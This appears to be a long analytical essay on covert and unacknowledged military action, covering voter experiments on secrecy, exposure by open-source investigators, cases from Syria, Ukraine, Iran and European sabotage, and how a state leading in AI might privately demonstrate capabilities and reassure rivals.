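Arbitter wants the theory tested over a longer period, and O'Rourke provides some relevant examples from earlier centuries. Venice planned or attempted about 200 foreign assassinations between 1415 and 1525, and foreign leaders tried to have Elizabeth I of England killed at least 20 times in the 1570s and 1580s. Rulers were acting secretly long before leaders learned about escalation from the First World War. These were plots rather than interventions in a war, so they don't contradict Carson's date for the modern practice, but they do show that rulers can find secrecy attractive without fearing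 a general war.

### Do voters punish secrecy?

Unlike historical cases, experiments can show what voters would have thought if a president had been open about a covert operation. *Why So Secretive?* (Myrick 2020) reports three such experiments, run in November 2018, each with a nationally representative sample of 1,000 American adults.

Every participant read about two imaginary crises, one involving a brutal dictator and the other a civil war that threatened to spread. In one crisis the US government told the public what it was doing, and in the other it kept the operation completely secret. Participants rated their approval from 1 to 7, then rated it again after learning whether the operation had succeeded.

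The first experiment also varied whether the government sent money and weapons or a small military force. In the second, some participants read that more than 80% of the public opposed American interference. In the third, they read that military experts agreed secrecy would not affect the outcome, so the government seemed to be hiding the operation for no good reason.

| Experiment | Effect of secrecy before the outcome was known | Effect of secrecy afterwards | Effect of success |
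|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Weapons or soldiers | −0.60 | −0.16 | +1.20 |
| 2. Public opposition | −0.57 | −0.29 | +1.21 |
| 3. Secrecy with no military benefit | −0.89 | −0.55 | +1.19 |

Participants disliked secrecy, but they cared much more about success. They did not object more to secrecy when the operation involved soldiers or faced public opposition, although public opposition did lower approval by about 0.3 points. Myrick repeated the first experiment with another 1,000 people, asking for a single rating after they had read everything, and found an even smaller effect of secrecy.

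Real events are consistent with this. Average support for intervening in Panama was 32% before the American invasion in December 1989 and 82.5% shortly afterwards, when the country's military ruler was in American custody.

These results weaken Weeks's worry that voters will punish a president for evading the usual checks, at least if the operation succeeds. As Myrick's discussion of *Covert Communication* implies, they also weaken one of that article's three sources of credibility, the political risk a leader takes at home by acting secretly. If that risk is small, accepting it gives a foreign rival little evidence of the leader's resolve.

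But the size of the penalty depends on when the secret comes out. Before participants knew the outcome, secrecy lowered their approval of the government by about half as much as success later raised it. Operations often leak while they are still under way, as Ford's did in Angola, and a president can't ask Congress to wait for the result. If the operation then fails, the government loses approval for both the secrecy and the failure.

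The hypothetical operations also showed the government in a favorable light, because no Americans died in any of them. Participants learned only that the government had kept a secret. Nixon's officials falsified records and tapped telephones to protect theirs, and voters might judge that more harshly than secrecy alone.

Myrick also mentions a 2012 poll that asked 1,000 Americans how far the United States should go to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. More of them chose military action than covert action. She points out that polls like this can't separate dislike of secrecy from doubts about whether it will work. But they suggest that some people who dislike covert action would rather see open force, so a president who hides an operation is not always hiding it from doves.

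Carson's theory depends on what people demand when a rival attacks their country's forces. Myrick's experiments did not measure this, because they asked Americans to judge their own government's secrets. A test would need to present the same deadly attack in two versions, one in which the rival admits it and one in which the rival denies it, and ask participants how their government should respond. Officials would be better participants than ordinary voters, because Carson also argues that a denial reassures decision-makers. Researchers could run a wargame with officials, keep the attack and casualties the same in every session, and record whether teams facing a denial chose milder retaliation.

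Other experiments suggest why partial secrecy may suit a government better than complete secrecy. Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014), in *The Secrecy Heuristic*, found in three experiments that people rate foreign policy information as higher quality when it is secret. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) argues from two survey experiments that information given to the press by unnamed officials can raise support for the use of force, because people infer that the policy is succeeding. That may be one reason press reports of the aid to the Afghan rebels reassured American hawks, as Carson suggests they did.

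## Does denial still limit escalation when the public can see the attack?

The Soviet pilots in Korea stayed out of the newspapers because hardly anyone except airmen and intelligence officers could see them. A government trying to hide such an air war today would face commercial satellites that photograph its airfields, bystanders who film falling aircraft, and soldiers who post pictures of themselves from places where the government denies having troops. Volunteers compare these images with maps and publish what they find, sometimes within hours.

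Winter-Levy thinks Carson's book treats this change too briefly. His example is the 2018 poisoning in England of Sergei Skripal, a Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain. Bellingcat, a group of online researchers, apparently identified the Russian agents responsible, and British officials reportedly learned of several of its findings shortly before the public did.

Public evidence of an attack makes tacit collusion harder, because a government can keep its rival's secret only if nobody else has the evidence, and private investigators usually want to publish theirs. Covertness should therefore now be much less effective at hiding attacks from hawks, even if states can still use it to show restraint. Carson expects states to rely more on open secrets, but Winter-Levy complains that he doesn't explore what would follow.

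### Fewer covert operations, or less secret ones?

Governments may give up on covert action when exposure is likely. Joseph and Poznansky (2018), in *Media technology, covert action, and the politics of exposure*, studied American attempts to subvert foreign governments during the Cold War. They found that leaders were less likely to choose covert action when the target country had dense communications networks, which make exposure more likely. The result held for five measures of those networks. They suggest that Cold War-style covert operations may be a thing of the past.

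Cormac and Aldrich (2018), in *Grey is the new black*, question this prediction because they think deniability was rarely plausible even during the Cold War, especially when it involved secret armies of up to 40,000 people. For example, President Nasser of Egypt sent a Christmas card to the men running Britain's secret war against his forces in Yemen.

Cormac and Aldrich blame the confusion between hidden and unacknowledged action on official American texts, which describe covert action as activity in which the government's role is neither apparent nor acknowledged, as if the two always went together. British officials were already separating the two in 1964. They called an operation "untraceable" if nobody could prove that Britain was responsible, and "deniable" if ministers could still disown it in Parliament even though there might be decent evidence of British involvement. Cormac and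 Aldrich call the second kind implausible deniability, another name for an open secret.

Joseph and Poznansky's result is evidence against the idea that exposure is harmless, since American presidents would otherwise have had little reason to avoid covert action where exposure was likely. But those presidents had to worry about voters, Congress and a reputation for respecting other countries' sovereignty. Suspected Russian sabotage has increased in Europe even though its communications networks are among the densest in the world. Exposure probably deters leaders only if someone who matters to them will punish them for it.

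### What a government gains from a denial nobody believes

Cormac and Aldrich find some uses for implausible denial that are familiar from Carson's work, such as showing resolve without starting an open war, and others that are less benign. A denial can slow down an alliance like NATO, whose members have to agree on what happened before they can agree on a response. It can also frighten people. If everyone knows that Moscow sometimes sends assassins and never admits it, people start to suspect Moscow of things it didn't do, and it seems more powerful than it is. The historian Adrian Hänni, writing for Centrum Balticum, treats the attack on Skripal and the 2006 murder of another defector, Alexander Litvinenko, as messages to the public. On that reading, a successful cover-up would have kept the public from getting the message.

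Governments also use hints to appear more active than they are. In 1980 the British foreign secretary, Lord Carrington, refused to deny that MI6 was sending arms to Afghanistan, although Britain was doing less than the rumours implied. He thought a denial would expose him to criticism at home and give Moscow less reason to seek a settlement.

Duffield (2024), in *A narrative approach to analysis of covert action*, argues that the stories about threats that matter to a leader's key supporters create the demand for covert action. That would help explain why leaders tolerate so much exposure.

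Some of Cormac and Aldrich's evidence is weaker than it looks. They say President Kennedy's approval rating rose to 82% after the Bay of Pigs landing in 1961 because he looked like a man of action. But Kennedy had publicly accepted responsibility for the failure by then, so his popularity is little evidence of the value of denial. Their examples show that leaders carry on after exposure, but not that they wanted to be exposed.

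Signalling through covert action has disadvantages. A signal fails if the target can't read it, as happened in the 1960s when British raids made little impression on an Indonesian army with poor internal communications. Rumours are also hard to control, and a government that benefits from suspicion will also be blamed for things it had nothing to do with. During the insurgency in Iraq, many people believed that the CIA had paid looters to steal hospital equipment.

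### Drawing attention on purpose

Joseph and Malis argue that open pressure can make covert action easier to deny. When a government's enemy suddenly falls from power, people wonder whether that government was behind it, which they call the problem of unexplained success. A public action solves this problem by serving as a "cover story" that gives people another explanation.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that voters think their government secretly intervenes in 200 out of every 1,000 crises like this one. Covert action succeeds 60% of the time and is exposed half the time, so there are 60 hidden successes. In the other 800 crises, the enemy falls by luck 10% of the time, which adds 80 unexplained successes. Voters who see an unexplained success should therefore put the chance of covert action at 60/140, or about 43%.

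Now suppose the government also imposes public sanctions in all these crises, and voters believe that sanctions alone work 40% of the time. There are now 76 hidden covert successes and 320 successes without covert action. The same voters should put the chance of covert action at 76/396, or about 19%. The sanctions don't have to work, as long as voters think they might.

The paper opens with the example of Eisenhower's public confrontation with Castro. Eisenhower eliminated Cuba's sugar quota in December 1960 and broke off diplomatic relations the next month, a symbolic step because the ambassador had already left. American intelligence privately expected the Soviets to offset the economic pressure, but outsiders didn't know that, and one exile leader predicted that economic paralysis would bring Castro down within three months.

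These steps attracted attention, and the *New York Times* soon reported speculation about an invasion force. This is a drawback of cover stories in the model, where they increase suspicion at first and reduce it only after a success. The Bay of Pigs landing failed, so there was never a success to explain. Guatemala in 1954, the paper's main case, fits better because the elected president, Jacobo Arbenz, resigned after the CIA had trained and armed 480 rebels.

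Better exposure technology makes cover stories less useful. If covert action came to light 90% of the time in the example, there would be only 12 hidden successes alongside the 80 lucky ones, and even without sanctions voters would put the chance of covert action at 13%. They could reasonably take the absence of evidence as a sign of innocence. In the model, a leader who faces a high enough risk of exposure gives up covert action altogether because the audience punishes leaders it catches. The same risk wouldn't restrain a government that expects to be caught and doesn't much mind.

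### Four exposed operations

Four cases since 2007 show what happens when exposure comes quickly.

| Case | Who knew | Who denied it | Who stayed silent | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's air strike on a Syrian reactor, September 2007 | Israel, Syria and the United States; the press had much of the story within weeks | Syria denied that the building was a reactor | Washington until April 2008, Israel until March 2018 | No Syrian retaliation |
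| Russian forces in Ukraine, 2014 | Almost everybody, within days or weeks | Russia | None of its main opponents | Sanctions, but no Western troops; an open invasion in 2022 |
| The clash at Khasham, Syria, February 2018 | Both governments at once, and both publics within about a week | Russia denied that its armed forces took part | American officials said little about Russian deaths for two months | No retaliation |
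| North Korean troops fighting for Russia, 2024–25 | The public, from October 2024 | North Korea, while Russia avoided the question | None of their main opponents | More American help for Ukraine; both governments admitted it in April 2025 |

In 2007, Syria complained that Israeli aircraft had entered its airspace but said they had hit nothing important. It then cleared the site, as commercial satellite pictures soon showed. Israeli officials later explained that they had kept quiet so that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, would not feel he had to respond. Assad also had reason to play down the raid, since he could hardly protest the loss of a reactor he had hidden from international inspectors. The United States published its evidence seven months later, and he still did not retaliate. Either the silence was needed only until tempers cooled, or he had never intended to fight.

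Cormac and Aldrich say that Israel also wanted the raid to show resolve to Iran, which required Iran to see through the secrecy. Iran very probably did, but it kept enriching uranium.

At Khasham, several hundred fighters, many of them from the Russian mercenary company Wagner, attacked a position where American special forces were working with Kurdish-led allies. American officers telephoned their Russian counterparts, who said no Russian forces were involved. American aircraft and artillery then bombarded the attackers for hours. Cormac and Aldrich write that dozens of Russians died and that non-acknowledgement helped defuse the crisis.

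Denial could still work after the public learned of the deaths in eastern Syria. Russians were reading about them within days, and in April the director of the CIA, Mike Pompeo, told a Senate hearing that a couple of hundred Russians had been killed. Moscow needed a reason to treat the dead as private citizens, and it had one because they worked for a mercenary company, Wagner. In 2023 President Putin said that the Russian state had fully funded Wagner, but by then the crisis was over. Russia might have let the matter drop even without deniability, because it had far more to lose than to gain from fighting the United States in Syria.

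The Ukrainian case is less encouraging. In February 2014, Russian soldiers without insignia took over Crimea, and Putin described them as local self-defence forces. In April, a month after Russia annexed the peninsula, he admitted that Russian troops had been there. He admitted only that some Russians were carrying out military tasks in the Donbas, in eastern Ukraine, and denied sending regular units. Kyiv and NATO published evidence to the contrary. According to Cormac and Aldrich, Western news organisations still reported the Russian denials respectfully, which left some room for doubt.

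They also suggest, following Carson, that the denials signaled to Washington that Moscow would pursue its interests by limited means. The West responded with sanctions rather than troops. But President Obama did not much want to fight Russia over Ukraine in any case, and the admission about Crimea did not provoke a military response either. Any promise of restraint in the denials no longer held by February 2022, when Russia invaded openly. That war was still going on in late 2026. As with Germany in Spain, a government's wish to keep one war small was a poor guide to what it would do later.

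North Korea's intervention fits Carson's theory worst. In October 2024, South Korean intelligence announced that North Korean soldiers were going to fight for Russia. A North Korean diplomat called the reports groundless rumours. When a reporter asked Putin about satellite images, he would neither confirm nor deny them. Ukraine said that the soldiers carried false Russian identity papers. In November, President Biden let Ukraine fire longer-range American missiles into Russia, and officials linked the decision to the North Koreans' arrival. The main American response therefore came before Russia and North Korea admitted the deployment. They admitted it in April 2025, and no comparable response followed.

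The admission in April 2025 that North Korean troops had fought in Russia's Kursk region does not show that acknowledgement is harmless. By then a new American president wanted a settlement, and Russia had just announced that it had driven Ukrainian forces out of Kursk. There was credit to claim and little left for secrecy to protect. The admission also came with a legal argument that the troops were helping to defend Russian territory under a mutual defence treaty. That argument had been available all along, so Poznansky's legal explanation for the earlier secrecy is unconvincing.

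Four hand-picked cases can't settle much, but silence worked in the two that lasted a single night. In the two long campaigns, the opponents published what they knew. Carson designed his theory for long campaigns and excluded isolated raids. Perhaps governments can still ignore a single embarrassing event, while a continuing deployment keeps giving investigators new evidence and opponents a reason to rally support against it.

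### How Israel and Iran came into the open

For more than a decade, Israel and Iran attacked each other's ships and computer systems, Iran armed militias against Israel, and Israel killed Iranian nuclear scientists. Neither government claimed responsibility for most of this.

On 1 April 2024, an air strike on Iran's embassy compound in Damascus killed several senior officers, including a general. Israel did not acknowledge the strike, but Iran immediately blamed it. On 13 April, Iran launched more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel, its first open attack on Israel from Iranian territory. Six days later, there were explosions near the Iranian city of Isfahan. Israel again said nothing, but this time Iranian officials played the attack down and Iran did not retaliate.

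Israel's silence was the same in both cases, so it can't explain why Iran responded differently. The Damascus strike killed well-known men in a building that Iran regarded as its own soil, and no official could pretend that this was minor. Near Isfahan the damage was small, and Iran's government controlled what people could see of it. Denial by the attacker seems to have helped only when the victim could also believably play down the attack.

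After that, the two governments fought more and more openly. In October 2024 Iran fired about 200 ballistic missiles at Israel, and Israel responded with air strikes that it announced publicly. In June 2025 Israel openly attacked Iran's nuclear programme and military leaders, starting a 12-day war that drew in American bombers. At the end of February 2026, the United States and Israel began a larger war against Iran.

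By June 2025 Israel was no longer trying to limit the conflict in the old way, so its attack that month does not show that secrecy failed. Its leaders described the nuclear programme as a threat to the country's survival, and destroying it took more aircraft than anyone could hide. Schuessler and Reiter would both have expected this. Denial can help governments limit a conflict, but it gives them no reason to want limits. The Damascus strike is a better example of failure, because Israel did not acknowledge its part and was still attacked openly in return.

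### Sabotage in Europe

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, European governments have blamed Moscow for arson, damaged railways, drone flights and assassination plots. Nobody knows how large the campaign is. *Russia linked to 151 hybrid warfare operations in Europe since 2022* (The Moscow Times, 2026) reports a Dutch think tank's count of 151, while *Russian sabotage & cyber attacks hit all time high* (Cole, 2026) gives the risk firm Dragonfly's total of more than 800 potentially linked incidents by August 2026. The two counts are six months apart, which is far too little time to explain the difference.

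Three counts show incidents increasing. *Russia's Shadow War Against the West* (Jones, 2025) found that attacks nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. Dragonfly counted 194 incidents in the first eight months of 2026, 62% more than a year earlier, although over a third were stray military drones from the war in Ukraine. The International Institute for Strategic Studies found that sabotage rose 16% in the year to September 2026, according to The Insider's *Russian acts of sabotage in Europe up 16% over the past year* (2026). In August somebody attempted a drone attack on a Ukrainian transport plane at Leipzig/Halle Airport.

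Russia denies all the accusations, and its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, rejected them again in September 2026. After European governments expelled about half of the Russian intelligence officers working under diplomatic cover, Moscow turned to local criminals and people recruited online. Dragonfly estimates that Russian officers carried out 64% of incidents before 2022, but fewer than one in ten since 2024. Phone and satellite images are good evidence of what happened, but they can't always show who paid for it. A photograph of an arsonist is much weaker evidence of Moscow's involvement if he is a local man who answered an advertisement.

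European governments respond differently. The Baltic states made 89 arrests over 100 incidents, while Germany, France and Britain together made 69 over 210. The mix of incidents explains some of the gap, since drone flights and cyberattacks have not led to arrests. RUSI's *Russia is Losing* criticises Europeans for still treating most incidents as isolated crimes. This looks a little like tacit collusion, because a government that calls a fire a crime doesn't have to decide whether it was an act of war. But prosecutors need evidence that will stand up in court, and The Moscow Times notes that it is difficult to identify the culprits conclusively. These governments also often accuse Russia in general terms, so they are hardly keeping its involvement secret.

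No European government has answered Russia's sabotage campaign with open force, and Russia and NATO have not gone to war. But the campaign has grown more violent. According to Cole, half of the sabotage since June 2026 hit military sites or arms companies, up from fewer than one incident in ten before that. The News International's *Europe facing growing Russian sabotage threat as attacks surge, report warns* (2026) reports that the institute fears an attack with mass casualties. Burchell (2026), in *The Danger of Standing Still*, calls the campaign "more frequent, physical, and overt" and attributes this partly to Russia's growing boldness. Ålander, in *Russia's warfare in Europe is becoming less hybrid*, also sees Moscow moving away from ambiguity.

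Moscow seems to be getting most of the benefit of denial in Europe, where the fear of escalation mainly restrains the victims of sabotage. In Korea, both sides accepted limits, and American analysts could work out roughly where the Soviet ones were. *War Without End* (Greene, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) warns that Europe is allowing Russia to set the terms. NATO has never said when sabotage would count as an armed attack on a member, and Dragonfly's chief intelligence officer thinks the threshold is unclear to both sides. Sabotage also offers few of the conspicuous stopping places that Schelling thought limits needed.

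Some European governments are losing patience. ICCT's *In the Media* (2025) points to a November 2025 Politico article, with a headline about retaliating against Russia, on how they were reassessing their responses. Dragonfly's most likely scenario for 2027, at 40%, is frequent low-level sabotage without a direct military clash. It gives a 25% chance to a scenario in which Europe hits back, for instance with cyberattacks or by stopping the ships that Russia uses to evade sanctions. A successful attack on an aircraft would be much harder to leave to the police than a failed one, whatever Moscow said about it.

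### Which purposes still need a secret?

To surprise an enemy, a state often needs to keep its plans secret for only a few days, as in Crimea. A government trying to avoid opposition from doves at home has to keep the public unaware for much longer, ideally until the operation has succeeded. Phones and satellites have made this harder, at least for governments whose voters can punish them. The quiet concessions that Kurizaki describes also require real secrecy.

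Denial can still give leaders some protection from hawks. At Khasham and near Isfahan, people knew that something had happened, but not how bad it was or whether their government had to treat it as an attack. Governments may no longer be able to hide a battle, but they can sometimes hide the number of dead or dispute whose soldiers they were. That can be enough to hold off pressure to retaliate for a few weeks if both sides want to let the matter drop. It was not enough in Damascus, where the victims' names and the building were public at once.

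Denial helps a state avoid setting a legal precedent almost as well when the public can see the attack, because that benefit never depended on secrecy. Denial can also still signal restraint, but the signal weakens with repetition. A rival may infer from one unacknowledged strike that the attacker wants to stop there. After several hundred acts of sabotage, European officials have good reason to read each new denial as a sign that more attacks are coming.

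An attack that Moscow denies can intimidate people only if they believe Moscow was responsible, but Moscow also has to leave just enough doubt to make retaliation awkward. A government that uses denial this way relies on its opponents' fear of escalation and has no particular interest in reducing that fear.

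## Could an AI leader show rival governments its capabilities in private?

In the historical cases, rivals mostly knew what the other side could do. American officials knew in 1950 that the Soviet Union had fighter aircraft, but not whether Stalin would risk using them against Americans. He showed that he would by sending pilots to Korea.

An AI leader (a state, or a company together with its home state, whose AI systems are clearly more capable than its rivals') would have to prove more, because its rivals would need evidence both that it is willing to use its systems and that the systems can do what it claims. A satellite can photograph fighters on a runway, but a photograph of a data centre shows very little about what the models inside it can do.

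Much of this difficulty disappears once a model is on sale, because a rival's engineers can buy access and test it. The difficulty remains for unreleased models and secret government uses.

Willingness does little to deter a rival without proof. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recalls that Henry Kissinger defined deterrence as capability multiplied by will and by the opponent's belief in both, so without that belief there is no deterrence.

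### What a state loses by showing a secret capability

Unlike most weapons, a clandestine capability loses much of its value once the adversary understands it. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long 2017) gives the example of alleged American efforts to disable North Korean missiles before launch, using cyberattacks and electronic warfare. If North Korea learned which weaknesses these techniques exploit, it could fix them.

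A government that leads in AI can keep a capability secret, but then the capability deters nobody. It can claim to have the capability without offering proof, but a rival will probably not believe it. Or it can demonstrate the capability, but the rival can then start work on a defence. In the 1960s the United States became very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, and kept this secret for fear that Moscow would make its submarines quieter. A spy ring eventually told the Soviets, and the Americans needed years to recover even part of the tracking ability they had lost.

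Governments sometimes choose to reveal their capabilities. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long (2020) argue that in long peacetime competitions, governments are more likely to reveal a capability when it can potentially be duplicated and when the adversary's ability to counter it is in doubt. In an earlier essay, they contrast a capability that can be duplicated with a "unique, irreplaceable" one. So duplication matters at least partly because a state with another way of doing the same job loses less if the rival blocks the capability it revealed.

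Two American decisions from the early 1980s illustrate the conditions. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States had a programme called CANOPY WING for interfering with the Soviet command system, including its control of nuclear forces. Washington kept the programme secret because it had nothing to replace it with and Moscow could probably have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily. But in 1983, after the Soviets shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration published intercepted Soviet radio traffic to prove that Moscow was lying about the attack. The ability to intercept such traffic was useful but hardly unique. To stop the interception, the Soviets would have needed expensive new procedures and encryption, and their Air Defence Forces were likely to resist a major overhaul. During the Korean War, Washington had kept similar intercepts to itself.

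A state may be able to avoid the trade-off by showing what a capability does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s the United States apparently let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft were effective, and fed them false information about the technology. In 1988 the CIA found no evidence that Moscow had built a system to counter stealth. The evidence that the deception caused this is thin, since it comes partly from a man who helped design the deception, and the Soviets might have failed anyway. Holmes nonetheless recommends the same approach for weapons in general. He also warns that a weapon can be kept too secret, because forces that never practise with it may find that it works badly in a war.

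In *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu identify three other reasons to reveal capabilities during a crisis: to avoid using force directly, to lower the risk of a confrontation escalating out of control, and to make up for weakness on the battlefield. The first is the most likely motive for an AI leader, since it would hope to get its way without a fight.

### Flaws, research leads and weapons

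Green and Long's conditions give different answers for different AI capabilities.

Suppose an AI system finds a flaw that lets it into a rival air force's network. The rival can fix a single flaw quickly once it knows where to look, so the leader has a reason to hide it. But if the system finds hundreds of such flaws, the leader can reveal one as proof that it has others, and lose little by doing so. This works less well against a rival whose own AI is not far behind, because that rival can search all its software for similar flaws. It works worst for a flaw in something as basic as encryption, because the leader may have only one, and the rival can switch to a different encryption method or use the discovery itself. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that American intelligence officials feared China could steal AI companies' recent work on breaking encryption.

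A rival can't disable a general research lead, such as having AI that improves AI much faster than human scientists can, just by knowing about it, so the lead isn't really a clandestine capability. The rival can still spend more on its own research, steal the model, or imitate it through distillation, training a cheaper model on the better one's answers. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes a White House memo from April that accused Chinese actors of distilling American models on an industrial scale. If rivals are going to copy the lead anyway, the leader loses little by showing it, and both conditions favour doing so. One drawback is that everyone else learns what to work on once they know it is possible.

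Whether an AI leader could show a rival an AI-designed weapon in private depends on how the weapon works. A very large swarm of cheap drones would be dangerous even to an army that had studied them. A sensor that could find submarines anywhere in the sea, which *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls a "transparent ocean", would be more like the submarine tracking of the 1960s. It would be extremely valuable, probably hard to replace, and open to countermeasures. A design alone would also prove very little to the rival until somebody had built and tested the weapon.

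The safest capabilities to show are those the leader has in quantity or that a rival can't easily block, but the most frightening capabilities are often unique.

### Three private ways to prove it

The simplest way is a closed briefing, in which officials, perhaps with a company's engineers, describe the system to their counterparts. They can say exactly what they are claiming and what they want in return. But a government could give an impressive briefing without having the capability it describes. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see American proposals to limit a capability as a trap. They would have an obvious reason to suspect that a briefing was meant to scare them into concessions.

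Green and Long describe classified American wargames in which the players are told only that a secret programme works, and have to take that on trust. One wargamer called such programmes "magic pixie dust". A foreign government has much less reason than these insiders to accept such an assurance.

The leader could instead produce a result that the rival can check, ideally on a problem the rival has chosen. For example, the rival might hand over a message encrypted with a cipher it trusts and see whether the leader can read it. The leader would not have to explain its method, and because the rival chose the problem, the leader could not have picked one lucky success from many failures.

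Passing a test can be much stronger evidence than a claim in a briefing, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 20% chance that the leader has the ability. If a leader with the ability would claim it in a briefing 90% of the time, and one without it would bluff 60% of the time, the briefing raises the rival's estimate only to about 27%. If a leader with the ability would pass the test 90% of the time, and one without it only 5% of the time, passing raises the estimate to about 82%.

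But the result shows only that the leader can solve this kind of problem. It gives little evidence about whether the leader's AI can design a weapon, and it may not even prove that AI did the work, since a spy could have stolen the key to the cipher. The rival would also know at once which cipher to stop using. And the rival might refuse to take part, because its choice of problem would reveal something about what it relies on.

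The leader could also carry out a limited operation that only the rival would notice, such as leaving a harmless file on a computer inside a closed military network. Of the three routes, this one most resembles the covert interventions of the Cold War. It tests the ability under real conditions and shows that the leader is willing to take risks.

A file left in a rival's network is the easiest signal to misunderstand. The rival has to find the file, work out who left it, and decide that it is a message and not preparation for an attack. If any of these steps fails, the message is lost, as it was in Britain's raids on Indonesia. The sender could explain the file by telephone, but the call would be an admission that the rival could record and publish. The rival's investigators would also be trying to find out how the sender got in.

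| Route | Would the rival understand it? | Would the rival believe it? | Would it reveal the method? | Would it provoke the rival? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed briefing | Yes, since the leader can explain itself | Not much, without other evidence | Hardly at all | Probably not, unless it came with a threat |
| Result the rival can check | Yes, if the rival's experts can explain it to its leaders | Yes, for that kind of task | Partly, since the answer shows what is vulnerable | Possibly, if it implies a wider ability |
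| Limited operation | Perhaps not, without an explanation | Yes, if the rival traces it to the leader | Often, once investigators find the way in | Very likely, since it is an intrusion |

A leader could combine these routes by saying in a briefing what its system will do and then letting the rival check. This would be clearer than an unexplained operation and more believable than a briefing alone. For a research lead, it is probably the best option, because the rival would learn little it could use to counter that lead.

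A company would find it hard to do any of this alone. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) reports that Chinese military researchers consistently connected Google DeepMind's abilities with American state power after its AlphaGo system learned to play the board game Go better than any human. If a company demonstrated its system in Beijing, its hosts might take this as a message from Washington even if Washington had not approved it. The company would also be giving away some of what it sells. In May 2026, Semafor noted a New York Times report that Anthropic had refused to let a Chinese think tank use its new model, Mythos.

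Mythos also raises the question of whether private proof is necessary. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese officials privately worried about the model because they could not get it and feared that somebody could turn it into a cyberweapon. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that many Chinese technologists were impressed "to the point of despair". As far as anyone has reported, this happened without American officials arranging a secret demonstration. Anthropic had made its alarm clear to the Trump administration, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was worried enough after meeting the heads of major banks to advise that the government review future models. This visible worry in Washington was probably more convincing than a private briefing, because it wasn't meant to impress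 Beijing. But the public could see it too, which is a drawback for a government that wants to keep its own citizens unaware.

### Why proof may alarm the rival

Suppose a demonstration works and the rival is fully convinced. Hendrycks and colleagues expect it to think seriously about sabotage.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, could threaten the survival of every other state. If that state lost control of the AI, everyone would be in danger. Rivals would therefore threaten to sabotage any superintelligence project that seemed close to succeeding, and this threat would stop governments from bidding for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side can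 attack without being destroyed. They think it already describes the position of the leading AI states.

The sabotage could range from covertly degrading a training run (the long computation that produces a model) to physically attacking data centres. A spoiled training run would suit tacit collusion well, since few people outside the company would know about it.

But this kind of secrecy can easily prevent sabotage from deterring anyone. If the engineers mistake the sabotage for an ordinary fault, they will fix it and start again, so the attack will only delay the project. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want governments to tell each other clearly which steps would lead to which responses, and they recommend transparency into data centres. They also want the data centres to be far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Transparency could give a rival some of the evidence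 that a private demonstration would, but it would also help the rival choose its targets.

Showing a capability is most dangerous when the rival can see where the project is heading and still has a chance to stop it. Before then, a modest ability gives the rival little reason to attack, and once the leader's advantage is overwhelming, an attack may come too late to help. The leader might also most want to show its capability during this middle period, to win concessions before others catch up.

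### Can the leader promise restraint?

An AI leader could try to prevent an attack by reassuring its rivals while showing them its capabilities. Patell and Guest examine how the United States might convince other states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it easily could. They call this strategy restraint.

One obstacle is the power shift problem. Rivals can learn from a country's signals how it behaves while other states can still constrain it, but they need to know what it would do once they no longer could. A penalty that looks large today may seem trivial to a government that AI has made far richer. An aggressive government could therefore pretend to be restrained, wait until it had the advantage, and then break its word.

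The other obstacle, the type shift problem, is that even a sincere government's intentions can change. Officials leave office, and those who remain may change their minds, perhaps because they suddenly have so much power. A rival could believe everything the current president said and still worry about the next one. Standard models of signalling omit this problem because they assume that a state's intentions stay the same.

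Public promises don't help much, because American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States gained from breaking it. A private promise made alongside a private demonstration would be even weaker, because voters wouldn't know about it.

Patell and Guest think the task is easier when rivals are unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get it, and whether the country would use it against them. A successful demonstration could remove much of the first two doubts by convincing rivals that the leader is strong, but it would also make the leader's promises matter more.

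Suppose a rival thinks there is a 60% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would then get it, and a 50% chance that the United States would then use it against the rival. The rival's estimate of the overall danger is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 15%. If a demonstration raises the first two figures to 90% each, that estimate rises to about 40%.

Suppose the rival counts being dominated as a loss of 100 and sabotage as a loss of 15, and that sabotage would remove the danger 60% of the time. Sabotage is then worthwhile when the danger is above 25%. The demonstration has raised the danger, as the rival sees it, above that level, even though the rival's view of American intentions hasn't changed. To bring the danger back below 25%, the United States would have to persuade the rival that it was less than about 31% likely to use its advantage.

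These numbers are invented, and nobody could measure the real ones, but they suggest that a leader should work on reassurance before it gives a demonstration.

Patell and Guest's strongest remedies are what they call foreclosure guarantees, steps that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to threaten its rivals' survival. Their more immediate proposals include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how a model should behave. But a rival would need a way to check that the model follows such a document and that the government has no other model without it. They admit that restraint is hard to make credible if everyone is certain that the United States alone will get powerful new capabilities. Credible restraint might still be possible with a great deal of policy work and some technical breakthroughs. The reassurance may not have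 to be permanent, because rivals may expect to catch up.

### How likely is an attack?

Some researchers think these fears are exaggerated. Patell and Guest write that estimates of the chance of preventive conflict vary widely, with Hendrycks and colleagues at the high extreme and a 2025 work by Burdette and colleagues at the low extreme.

Several sceptics doubt that AI could give any country a decisive advantage. To gain one, a country would need to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to an acceptable level, and many difficult technical conditions would have to hold at once. A rival that still had a secure nuclear deterrent would be safer waiting than attacking.

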